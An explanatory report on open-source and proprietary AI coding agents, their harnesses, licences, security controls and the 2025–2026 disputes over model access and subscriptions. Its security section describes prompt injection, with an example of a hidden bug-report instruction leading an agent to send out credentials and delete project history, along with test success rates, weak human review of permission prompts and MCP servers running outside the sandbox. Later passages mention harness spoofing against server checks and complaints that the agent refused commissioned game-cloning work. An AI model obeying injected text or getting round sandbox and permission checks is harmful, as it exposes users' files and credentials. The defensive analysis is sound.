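# Open-source AI coding agents and their proprietary rivals: access limits, licences and downstream risks

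## What a coding agent is and who controls its parts

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works in a loop on a software task, reading files, running commands and checking the results until the job is complete. It changes files directly on the user's own computer and runs the software to test the changes, whereas a chatbot proposes a fix that the user has to copy into the right file. Developers mostly start coding agents from a terminal, the text window in which they type commands, though several now also come as desktop apps and editor extensions.

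Some coding agents are open source, which means that their makers release the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Others are closed. This difference has a limited effect because the program a user installs is only one part of a working agent, along with the model, the computers that run the model and the account that lets the user reach them. A company can open one of these parts while keeping control of the rest.

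### How an agent fixes a failing test

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix three failing tests. A test is a short piece of code that checks whether part of the software behaves as it should. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows this task through four turns in Claude Code, a closed agent sold by the company, which also makes the Claude models.

At the start, the program sends the model her request, a set of standing instructions and a list of tools for tasks such as reading a file, editing a file and running a command. The model only produces text, so it cannot act on her computer directly. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and what to use it on. The first tool call is for the command that runs the tests. The program runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures, to the model. In the second turn, the model requests two files,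 the faulty code and the tests. In the third, it requests an edit to the code and another test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth reply contains only a sentence reporting the fix, and the loop ends because there is no tool call.

Developers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the instructions, tools, memory and permissions, and keeps the loop running. Anthropic writes in its glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

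*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's agent, resends the whole conversation with every request, including the files and command output from earlier steps. Companies measure and bill this text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the transcript reaches 100,000 tokens after 100 steps, but the harness has by then sent about five million in total. OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation if the new request begins with exactly the same text as the old one, so the Codex team takes care never to change the beginning. When the transcript grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Even with these savings, an agent running all afternoon can use far more computing than a person chatting for the same hours, which is a problem for a company that charges a flat monthly price.

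### From Aider to OpenCode

Paul Gauthier released Aider, an open-source program for working on code with a language model in the terminal, in 2023. *SWE-Agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) described an interface designed for the model instead of for a person, with its own commands for editing files, moving around a project and running tests. The agent solved 12.5% of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. That score is low by current standards, but it was far above what earlier models had managed without such an interface, so the harness contributed to performance separately from the model.

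The large companies followed in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February, OpenAI released Codex CLI in April and Google released Gemini CLI in June (CLI stands for command-line interface, a program that takes typed commands). OpenAI and Google published their agents' source code, but Anthropic did not. OpenCode, an open-source agent from outside the big laboratories, and OpenClaw, a general-purpose open-source agent, also appeared that year. OpenClaw applies the same kind of loop to everyday jobs such as handling email.

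### Four layers, each open or closed

When people call an agent open or closed, they usually mean its harness. The agent also depends on a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Most of the strongest models are closed, so only their makers and chosen partners have the weights. Other people can download and run an open-weight model under the licence its maker sets.

Someone then has to run the model. This may be the company that trained it, a cloud company with a contract or, for an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware. The last layer is the credential that admits a user to the service. The two main kinds are API keys and subscription logins. An API key gives access through the model's programming interface, and the provider normally bills by the token. A subscription login comes with a flat-rate plan, and the provider may limit it to its own programs. OpenAI's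 *Codex Manual* lists both a ChatGPT sign-in and an API key login.

OpenCode shows that an agent's layers can be loosely coupled. According to OpenCode's *The open source AI coding agent*, the program works with more than 75 model providers and with models on the user's own machine, and it accepts logins from ChatGPT Plus and Pro or from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Although Codex CLI comes from OpenAI, Bolin points out that users can also direct it to any server that supports the same programming interface.

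| Harness | Weights | Who runs the model | Credential | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | The model's maker | Subscription | Claude Code on a Claude Pro plan |
| Closed | Closed | A cloud company | Cloud account | Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock |
| Closed | Open | The model's maker | Subscription | Claude Code with a GLM model from the Chinese company Z.ai |
| Open | Closed | The model's maker | Subscription | OpenCode with a ChatGPT Plus login |
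| Open | Closed | The model's maker | API key | OpenCode with Claude, billed by the token |
| Open | Open | A hosting company | API key | OpenCode with a hosted Qwen model |
| Open | Open | The user | None | OpenCode with a downloaded model |

In the last row, nobody but the user can switch the agent off. In every other row, a company can end the arrangement by refusing the credential, retiring the model or changing its prices. The maker of a closed harness also has sole control over what goes into the next version.

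### What an open-source licence grants

Copyright gives the author of a program control over who may copy and change it, even if anyone can read the source code on the internet. With an open-source licence, the author lets everyone run the program for any purpose, study it, change it, and pass on copies with or without changes, all without having to ask or pay. The conditions are usually light. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 mostly require people to keep the copyright notice and the licence text, and they allow a company to build a closed product from the code. Other open-source licences require anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source on the same terms.

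If the maker of an open-source program abandons it or closes the next version, people who have the open version can keep using it and can develop it separately as a fork. This makes an open harness very hard to withdraw.

A software licence gives permission to copy and change particular code, but not to use the servers that run a model. When OpenCode sends a request to Claude, it uses computers that Anthropic or a partner operates, and a separate contract, the service terms, governs that use. The same holds when one company makes both the agent and the model. A developer may fork Codex CLI and rename it, but the fork's users still need an OpenAI account or a model from somewhere else. If a model's weights are open, users can also run the model themselves, but open weights don't entitle them to use anyone else's hardware.

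### Why an agent can do whatever its user can

An operating system decides what a program may do largely by whose account started it. When a developer starts an agent, it and the commands it launches run under her account. Without further limits, it can read her documents and stored passwords, delete her work and send data over the internet. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, describe this as running with the developer's "ambient" privileges over files, commands and the network. An ordinary code editor has much the same access, but its behaviour follows from its code, whereas an agent's next command depends on what a model has just read, and nobody can check that in advance.

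OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes two ways that makers limit the danger. A sandbox restricts which files and networks an agent's commands can reach. An approval mode sets which actions the agent may take without asking the user. Codex uses both. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, by default, the operating system blocks network access for commands and lets them change files only in the project folder and temporary directories. Codex asks the user before it goes further. Users can also turn off both the sandbox and the approval prompts, a combination OpenAI labels dangerous.

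OpenCode's *Security*, by contrast, states that the program has no sandbox and that its permission prompts are meant to keep users aware, not to isolate anything. Those prompts are rare under the standard settings. The base policy in OpenCode's *Permissions* allows nearly every action, including edits outside the project, with an exception for reading files where developers often keep passwords and keys. Users can write stricter rules, but real isolation requires running the program inside a container or a similar enclosure.

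Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the best figures so far on how well people review a coding agent's permission requests, and they suggest that people do it poorly. Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see, though this proves little alone because most requests are surely harmless. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. The 13.6% figure may well be too low for careful professionals, because testers in a practice environment have less to lose than developers on their own machines, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Those reasons don't as easily explain why testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after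 fifty or more prompts.

Because of these results, Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. Actions that the check classifies as safe run without user approval. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Prompt injection and MCP

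An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as web pages, bug reports and other people's code. Prompt injection is text placed in such material so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Chen and colleagues imagine a developer who asks an agent to summarise recent bug reports, one of which contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, sending her cloud credentials to a stranger and deleting the project's history. The activity log shows only ordinary-looking steps.

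The weakness arises because a language model has no division between commands and data. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with an old attack on databases in which an attacker enters data that the database runs as a command. Programmers can prevent that attack because a database can keep the two apart. Filters and special training make attacks on language models less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that anyone will ever remove the problem completely, and he advises designers to limit what a model could do if an attack succeeds.

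The odds of a successful prompt injection can be quite low. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, on agents available in July 2026. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded when an automated reviewer checked its requests and 19.03% when it had full access. Against Claude models with no permission checks, an average of 0.09% succeeded, so nearly all of their resistance in this test came from the model rather than the harness. The comparison is limited because Anthropic paid for it and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The testers also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model rather than the systems under test, and an attacker who could adapt to the target model would probably succeed more often.

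Agents also connect to outside tools, usually through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. A small program called an MCP server gives an agent access to a tool such as a calendar, a database or a design program, and any agent that supports the standard can use it. Anthropic created MCP and in December 2025 gave it to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) counted 10,000 active servers at the time. After the transfer, the existing maintainers kept control of technical decisions, and no single AI company owns the standard.

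Anyone can write an MCP server, and Red Hat's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* warns that a server on the user's own computer may execute any code. The harness's protections may not cover that server. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only commands run through Codex's own command tool, and that MCP servers must enforce their own limits. Codex always prompts the user before using an MCP tool labelled "destructive", but the tool's author supplies the label.

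## Codex CLI and Claude Code under two kinds of licence

Codex CLI and Claude Code do much the same job. Both run in a terminal, accept either a subscription login or an API key, and come from companies that sell access to their own models. The companies differ in what they let outsiders do with the harness. OpenAI publishes Codex CLI's code under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, while Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a finished program under its own terms.

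### What Apache 2.0 grants and requires

The Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) lets anyone who receives the code copy, change and redistribute it anywhere in the world, free of charge. The copyright grant is irrevocable, so OpenAI could not withdraw that permission for versions it has already published.

The licence also covers patents, which matters mostly to companies. Copyright protects a program's text, while a patent protects a method no matter who writes the code, so a company could in principle give its code away and then sue people for running it. Apache 2.0 prevents this by having everyone who contributes code also license any of their patents that the contribution would necessarily infringe. A user who sues anyone claiming that the software infringes a patent loses these patent licences on the day they file the suit.

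When someone passes copies on, they have to include the licence text, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. They don't have to publish their changes. A company could take Codex CLI, rewrite half of it and sell the result as a closed program, with its own terms for the parts it added. It could not use OpenAI's trademarks for the product, since the licence excludes them, and it would have no claim against OpenAI if the code were faulty.

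### Anthropic's terms for Claude Code

Anyone can download Claude Code, but the contract depends on the user's account. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms to API customers and companies on Team and Enterprise plans. Both prohibit reverse engineering, which means working back from the distributed program to a form a person can understand. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes an exception where the law overrides the ban.

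Anthropic's legal page for Claude Code, as it stood in November 2026, adds rules for companies that include the program in their own products. They must install and run the executable file exactly as Anthropic publishes it, with every login method left in place. Each end user must sign in with their own Claude subscription, Anthropic API key or cloud account. Usage is billed to that user, and the company may not pay for it or resell it. Anthropic can agree to exceptions.

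Suppose a firm rents out ready-made computers for software development. It may preinstall Claude Code and say so in plain text, but it may not use Claude Code's name in its own product's name. Its customers will pay separately for Claude. With Codex CLI, the firm could remove the ChatGPT login, connect a model of its choice and charge one price for everything.

If that model came from OpenAI, the firm would also need to follow OpenAI's services agreement. The May 2025 version lets customers build the API into their own applications and offer those to the public, but they may not sell API keys or lease out their accounts. Anthropic also lets developers build products on Claude with an API key, but they can't use a modified Claude Code to do so. They need another harness or Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

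Anthropic has also used copyright to protect the program. In April 2025 it sent a takedown notice against a developer who had reconstructed Claude Code's source, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), which credits TechCrunch. A takedown notice is a request for a website to remove material that the sender says infringes copyright. OpenAI would have no grounds for one against an ordinary copy of Codex CLI, because Apache 2.0 allows people to publish copies. Anthropic sent takedown requests on a much larger scale in 2026, after it accidentally released the source itself.

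### MIT and a licence with a two-year delay

OpenCode uses the short MIT licence, whose only condition is that every copy or substantial portion of the software include the copyright notice and licence text. Unlike Apache 2.0, MIT has no explicit patent grant and doesn't require changed files to be marked. These differences will rarely matter to an individual developer, but a large company may prefer to have the patent permission in writing.

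Crush, a terminal coding agent from Charm, has a more restrictive licence. *docs(legal): update license (#318)* (Becker, 2025) added the Functional Source License to the project. Under the standard wording in SPDX's public list of software licences (*Functional Source License, Version 1.1, MIT Future License*), anyone may read, change and redistribute the code for any purpose except a "Competing Use". That means offering the software to others in a commercial product that replaces it, replaces another product Charm has built on it, or does substantially the same thing. Each version also becomes available under MIT two years after Charm releases it.

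A bank could therefore adapt the latest Crush for a thousand of its own programmers, but a start-up would have to wait two years to sell a hosted copy. By then the code would probably have little commercial value, since neither Codex CLI nor Claude Code was on the market two years before December 2026. Everyone can see the code of a new version of Crush, but the ban on competing use means it is not open source in the sense used here. Becker's change left an older portion, with a copyright notice dated March to May 2025, under MIT. Anaconda's package listing, *crush*, still gave both licences in May 2026.

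| What an outsider may do | Codex CLI (Apache 2.0) | OpenCode (MIT) | Crush (FSL, then MIT) | Claude Code (Anthropic's terms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, and the terms ban reverse engineering |
| Change it | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for a competing product | No |
| Redistribute it | Yes, with the licence, notices and marked changes | Yes, with the notice and licence | Yes, with the licence, but not in a competing product | Only preinstalled and unmodified, on Anthropic's conditions |
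| Build it into a product | Yes, even a closed one | Yes, even a closed one | Yes, but a competing product must wait two years | Only unmodified, with each user signing in and paying |
| Connect another model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Works in practice with Z.ai's GLM; the licence page has no rule on it |

### Clauses against building competitors

A second set of restrictions comes with the models and applies whichever harness sends the request.

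Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing AI models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. The terms included this clause by January 2024, a year before Claude Code came out. *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*, a May 2026 record by the contract-monitoring service ConductAtlas, contains wording that also covers resale. The consumer terms contain a similar ban.

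OpenAI's clause is narrower. Its business customers may not use output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, and its consumer terms also prohibit using output to develop competing models. Neither clause mentions other kinds of competing products. Going by the wording alone, a developer could use Codex to write a rival coding agent but would risk breaking the contract by using Claude Code to do the same.

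OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) also let customers use output to train models that classify or organise data, as long as they did not distribute those models, and to fine-tune models within OpenAI's own service. The clause in the 2025 agreement still contains an unspecified "Permitted Exception".

ConductAtlas points out that Anthropic does not define a competing product or service. This is a problem for customers because Anthropic sells a chatbot, a coding agent and office tools, and so competes with much of the software industry. It has long supplied Claude to Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, so it doesn't refuse every rival. But a smaller customer cannot tell from the text which rivals Anthropic would refuse.

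### How Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI lost access

Anthropic restricted three companies' use of Claude between June 2025 and January 2026. The reasons differed, and the public evidence for them ranges from a co-founder's explanation to a leaked memo.

Windsurf made a code editor with a built-in agent and bought much of its model capacity directly from Anthropic. In June 2025 it announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of this capacity for the Claude 3.x models with less than a week's notice, VentureBeat later reported. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, but Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) noted that the purchase was still unconfirmed.

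Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan then confirmed that the reported purchase was the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan called supplying a direct competitor with Claude "odd" and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Neither reason involved a breach of contract by Windsurf.

Windsurf lost its main supply of Claude over a sale to OpenAI that fell through. It withdrew direct access to Claude from its free users and asked them to supply their own API keys, then restored direct access for paying users some weeks later. Windsurf's executives went to Google and the rest of the company merged with Cognition, another maker of coding tools.

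Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI itself became public on August 1, 2025, and this time Anthropic alleged a breach. Its spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

How the staff used Claude is less certain. According to a Wired report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety-related prompts. OpenAI defended this as standard industry benchmarking and pointed out that it had not cut off Anthropic in return. Anthropic agreed that benchmarking and safety evaluation were legitimate and said it would continue to allow access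 for them. The disagreement seems to be about whether OpenAI only evaluated Claude or also used it in building GPT-5, which the companies' statements don't settle.

The evidence on the xAI case comes mostly from journalist Kylie Robison, who published parts of a January 2026 memo. In it, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that Anthropic's models had stopped responding in Cursor. Wu wrote that Cursor had described this as a new Anthropic policy towards all major competitors, so the claim about the policy is third-hand. VentureBeat's unnamed sources called the cut-off an enforcement of commercial terms. VentureBeat links it to the clause against competing products but quotes no one at Anthropic on the reason. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* reports that Wu expected the cut-off to reduce productivity and push xAI to build its own coding product.

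xAI's developers had reached Claude through Cursor, a separate company that remained a customer. Buying through an intermediary did not protect them.

OpenAI has since used the same kind of power against Cursor. After Musk's company SpaceX acquired the editor, OpenAI set November 12, 2026 as the date for ending Cursor's direct access to its models, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Developers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys. OpenAI's stated reason, according to ZURB's *OpenAI cut off Cursor over a Musk feud, not anything Cursor did*, was that it could not be sure Musk's companies would follow its terms. The Apache licence on Codex CLI does not help Cursor in this dispute, because it lets Cursor copy the whole harness but gives it no access to OpenAI's models.

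### The case for publishing an agent and the case for keeping it closed

Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep Claude Code closed. The product's annualised revenue exceeded $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that at least some of its abilities come from the harness rather than the model. Ball (2026) argues in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* that rivals could compare the harness code with their own and narrow Anthropic's lead in coding, or even overtake the company.

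OpenAI accepts that risk with Codex CLI, presumably because it expects to earn its money from the models and sees a widely used harness as a way to bring in customers. It can also use outsiders' improvements in its closed products, because code submitted to an Apache 2.0 project is covered by the same licence unless the contributor states otherwise. OpenAI still decides which changes to accept into Codex CLI.

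Another argument for a closed program is that altered versions are hard to support. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, used this argument in January 2026 to defend Anthropic's block on subscription logins in other agents. Shihipar argued that unofficial harnesses cause faults Anthropic cannot diagnose, and that users then tend to blame the model. The concern is fair, since a company can test one official program far more thoroughly than many altered versions, but addressing it doesn't require closing the source. OpenAI can decline to support forks of Codex CLI, and the trademark clause already stops their makers from presenting them as OpenAI's product.

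The security argument seems weaker. After the 2026 leak, the security company Tanium warned that attackers would study Claude Code's source to learn how it handles files and how its safeguards work. Attackers have been able to study Codex CLI's source since its release, but so have people who look for flaws to fix them. Claude Code's source also didn't stay secret for long, because outsiders had reverse-engineered it within months.

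Users benefit from an open harness mainly because they can inspect and adapt it. In a 2025 introduction to Codex CLI, OpenAI invited developers to "see and contribute to how it develops". A company with unusual security rules can check what the program sends over the network and change it if necessary. Users of Claude Code have to rely on Anthropic's documentation, the settings it offers and what they can observe from outside.

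A dispute in autumn 2026 shows why people might want to inspect a harness. Around October 27, developers noticed that Claude Code had begun receiving an instruction not to recreate specific existing video games. Anthropic had not announced the change or listed it in the changelog, according to reports collected in International Business Times' *Claude Code Game Clone Ban Sparks Backlash*. Some developers complained that Claude Code refused work they had been commissioned to do.

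Anthropic's Addy Osmani then confirmed that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for Opus 5.5 because its usage policy prohibits using Claude to infringe intellectual property. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) found that the game restriction appeared only when people used Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, so using the model in another harness would probably avoid it.

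In an open harness, a user could find the code that adds such an instruction and remove it. Users found this one even though Claude Code is closed, because it appeared in a configuration entry. A provider could hide an instruction by adding it on its own servers, and reading the source of Codex CLI or OpenCode would not reveal it.

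## OpenCode and the dispute over Claude subscriptions

Until January 2026, many OpenCode users used Claude by signing in with a flat-rate subscription that cost $20 to $200 a month. They could have used the same models with an API key, but heavy users would have paid far more. Anthropic spent much of 2026 restricting this use of its subscriptions, though it softened or suspended its decisions more than once.

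### The January block and the February rule

On January 9, Anthropic's servers began rejecting requests from third-party harnesses that identified themselves as Claude Code. OpenCode and Clawdbot, the agent that later became OpenClaw, stopped working for people who had signed in with a Claude plan. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported the failures before Anthropic had commented publicly, while users were discussing them on X and sharing a patch.

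Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team then wrote that Anthropic had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness", according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's abuse filters had also banned some accounts, which he acknowledged was an error. By January 10 Anthropic had lifted all the bans it knew of. Shihipar pointed developers to the API as the supported route and invited the makers of other tools to get in touch.

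OpenCode's team responded quickly by launching its own $200 monthly plan, OpenCode Black, which reportedly relied on business access to the API. With OpenAI's help, the team also released a version of OpenCode that accepted ChatGPT plans.

In February, Anthropic added the restriction to Claude Code's documentation. The credentials of Free, Pro and Max plans were reserved "exclusively for Claude Code and Claude.ai", as quoted in *A Claude Code Subscription Is Not a Developer Credential*. The documentation prohibited using them in any other product, tool or service, including Anthropic's own Agent SDK. When developers protested, Anthropic replied that nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*. But The Decoder later noted that, until May, Agent SDK work shared the same limits as Claude Code and chat. Anthropic was therefore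 allowing in practice something its documentation prohibited.

On March 19, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, merged a change titled "anthropic legal requests" that removed the Claude login. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* reports that Anthropic had sent legal demands and that the change received 540 thumbs-down and 18 thumbs-up. People could still use Claude in OpenCode with an API key. A fork could restore the login, but Anthropic could refuse the fork's requests and ban its users.

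### The April change for OpenClaw

OpenClaw users had meanwhile kept running their agents on Claude plans. On April 3, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that plans would stop covering such tools at noon Pacific time the next day. Anthropic told customers by email that it would start with OpenClaw and extend the policy to all outside harnesses, according to The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy charging extra* (2026).

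In January, Anthropic had blocked outside harnesses at its servers, but the April change was mainly about price. Cherny told users that they could keep using their Claude login in these tools if they paid for "extra usage" (now called usage credits), which Anthropic bills at API rates on top of the subscription. They could also switch to an API key. Anthropic offered full refunds, and News Ghana's *Anthropic Ends Free Third-Party Access for Claude Code Subscribers* (2026) mentions discounts of up to 30% on bundles of extra usage. Subscribers had until April 17 to claim a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, which they could spend in third-party products (Anthropic, 2026).

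Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had joined OpenAI in February, said that he and the OpenClaw board member Dave Morin had tried to talk Anthropic out of its decision but had only delayed it by a week. He accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed harness and then locking out open source. Anthropic had added similar features in the preceding weeks, such as letting users ask Claude from their phone to find and send files on their computer. The timing lends his accusation some support but doesn't establish the motive, because heavy use of OpenClaw would have given Anthropic a reason to act even without a rival product.

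Cherny, who had contributed code to make OpenClaw cheaper to serve, replied that the decision was "more about engineering constraints". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) also questioned Steinberger's comparison with OpenAI and the Chinese companies that still supported OpenClaw. Steinberger had built the program around Claude, so Anthropic probably carried most of its traffic.

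### What a $200 plan is worth at API prices

Zed (2026), the maker of a code editor that works with many agents, estimated in May that Claude plans had subsidised agent use, giving subscribers roughly 15 to 30 times what the same money would buy at API prices. On that estimate, $200 a month bought use that would have cost $3,000 to $6,000 with an API key. Zed did not show its working, and it sells access to models itself, so the range is rough.

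Other estimates make it plausible for heavy users. *A Claude Code Subscription Is Not a Developer Credential* estimates that ten requests a day for a demanding job on Claude's Opus model cost about $200, or $4,000 over twenty working days. A Hacker News forum user quoted by VentureBeat thought it easy to use more than $1,000 worth of tokens in a month of Claude Code. That is only five times the price of the top plan, but it describes an ordinary busy month, and many subscribers must have used much less.

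News Ghana gives a far higher figure of $1,000 to $5,000 a day for a single OpenClaw agent, but names no source. At that rate, an agent would have reached the top of Zed's monthly range within six days, and Anthropic's limits would have stopped it. Some agents may have cost that much on an API key, but no subscriber could have got that much usage every day from a $200 plan.

None of these figures shows what Anthropic lost, because its API prices presumably include a margin over the cost of computing.

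A flat price works when most customers use less than they are entitled to, as people naturally do. A developer who directs an agent for six hours on each of twenty working days keeps it busy for at most 120 hours a month. An agent that runs day and night works for 720 hours, six times as many, and its owner can run several at once. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* similarly compares a person, who might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, with an autonomous coding agent, which can generate thousands of requests.

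Suppose 100 subscribers pay $200 each, and the company takes in $20,000. Subscribers who work by hand each use $100 of computing, while those who leave an agent running overnight and at weekends each use $2,000. If five subscribers run agents this way, computing costs $19,500 and the company has $500 left. If six do, computing costs $21,400 and the company loses $1,400. It can raise the price or lower the limits for everybody, or it can charge separately for agents, as Anthropic chose to do.

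On the first day of the block, Mark Jaquith, a developer, asked why Anthropic cared which program people used when they paid the same $100 or $200 and had the same usage limits in all of them. Most paid plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets every week, according to Anthropic's help pages, and OpenCode could not raise either. But it could lead more people to reach them, because an agent can resume work after the five-hour limit resets overnight, while its user is asleep.

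Outside harnesses could also cost Anthropic more for the same work. Anthropic designs Claude Code so that its servers can reuse earlier computation, and OpenAI does the same with Codex. Tools like OpenClaw often made poor use of this, according to VentureBeat (2026), and Cherny called them "really hard for us to do sustainably". This is the best answer to Jaquith, since two subscribers with identical limits could cost Anthropic different amounts. But programmers can fix this problem, and the code that Cherny gave OpenClaw was meant to do so.

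At the end of October, Anthropic renamed its $200 plan Ultra and removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026). The weekly limit stayed at ten times the allowance of the $20 Pro plan. Anthropic seems to have concluded that a weekly limit was enough to contain the cost, even if an agent used up the allowance without a break.

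### The credit that never took effect

On May 13, Anthropic announced that from June 15 subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for automated use, worth $20 on Pro and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. The credit would cover the Agent SDK, outside tools such as OpenClaw, and `claude -p`, a command that runs Claude Code on a single task without a conversation, usually from a script. Anthropic would charge this use at API rates, and unused credit would expire at the end of the month. Requests typed into Claude Code would still count against the ordinary limits.

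Anthropic presented the credit as an addition. "You don't pay extra," wrote Lydia Hallie, a member of its technical staff. This was fair for OpenClaw users, who had been paying by the token since April and would now get the first $20 to $200 free. But people who ran Claude Code through another program stood to lose a lot. Zed estimated that a heavy user of its program on the $200 plan was getting $3,000 to $6,000 worth of agent use, which would have fallen to $200 worth. Theo Browne, who makes videos for developers, said usage would be cut by a factor of 25 for several such programs and accused Anthropic of "disguising this as 'free credits'".

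Ben Hylak, a co-founder of the start-up Raindrop.ai, invited people to guess how many turns $20 would buy. It would buy one request in the demanding Opus job above, where ten requests cost $200.

Under the plan, Zed users could also pay very different prices for the same work, depending on how they opened Claude Code. Zed told them that they could keep their full subscription limits by running it in a terminal window inside the editor. If they reached it through ACP, the open protocol Zed uses to control outside agents, they would have to spend the credit.

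Anthropic suspended the change on June 15, the day it was due to start. It announced in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* that, for now, the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and "third-party app usage" would still draw on subscription limits. It gave no reason there.

On October 7, Anthropic introduced a different credit without removing any existing benefits. *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 a month, depending on the Max plan, and $20 or $100 a seat for Teams, up to $500 per team. Pro subscribers get nothing. Recipients can spend the credit on the API and the Agent SDK but not on interactive Claude Code, and it expires at the end of each billing period.

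The credit also works in any outside tool that accepts an API key, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 pointed out in *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026). A subscriber on the $200 plan can therefore run Claude in OpenCode again, up to $200 worth a month, without paying more. 新智元 calculated that $100 buys five million tokens of output from Opus 5.5. An agent would get far fewer, because the credit must also cover the large amount of text it sends to the model.

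### Which outside use a subscription covers now

Two of Anthropic's current statements seem to conflict. As of November 2026, Anthropic forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own applications or routing their users' requests through plan credentials, according to its legal page for Claude Code. But its help page on the Agent SDK still carries the June notice that third-party app usage counts towards subscription limits.

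The statements are mostly consistent if the rule depends on which program handles the login. A subscriber may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code with their own plan, even on another company's platform. The sign-in must go through Anthropic's process, and the other company may not collect or store the credential. Work done this way counts against the plan's limits. Anthropic confirmed in October that a subscriber's own use of `claude -p` or the Agent SDK while signed in to the plan also counts against those limits. The February wording had excluded the Agent SDK.

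OpenCode's old arrangement fails the test because OpenCode itself offered the login and sent the requests from its own harness. A commenter on Hacker News (2026) had drawn much the same distinction in April, saying that using the Claude credential in one's own agent was forbidden but running an agent inside Claude Code was fine.

In *Log in to your Claude account*, Anthropic also reserves the right to let paying subscribers use certain outside tools with their login, at its discretion, and to charge that use to usage credits. Pi, a coding agent with a built-in Claude login, seems to work this way, so subscribers can use it but lose their plan's discount. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduces Pi's warning that Anthropic will bill users per token instead of counting the use against their plan limits.

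| Arrangement | Allowed? | What pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Claude Code, signed in with the user's own plan, including on another company's platform | Yes | Plan limits |
| The subscriber's own use of `claude -p` or the Agent SDK, signed in with the plan | Yes | Plan limits |
| An outside harness with its own Claude login | Only where Anthropic chooses to allow it | Usage credits, at API rates |
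| An outside harness with an API key | Yes | API rates, with the monthly credit used first on eligible plans |
| An outside app that uses linked billing (in testing) | Yes | The customer's API account |

It remains unclear whether subscribers can use their plans with third-party apps built on the Agent SDK. The June notice suggests that such use draws on the plan, but the legal page tells the companies that build these apps to use API keys. Anthropic's October update mentions the Agent SDK and `claude -p` but not third-party apps. A company planning such an app would be wise to follow the legal page, because Anthropic reserves the right to enforce it without notice.

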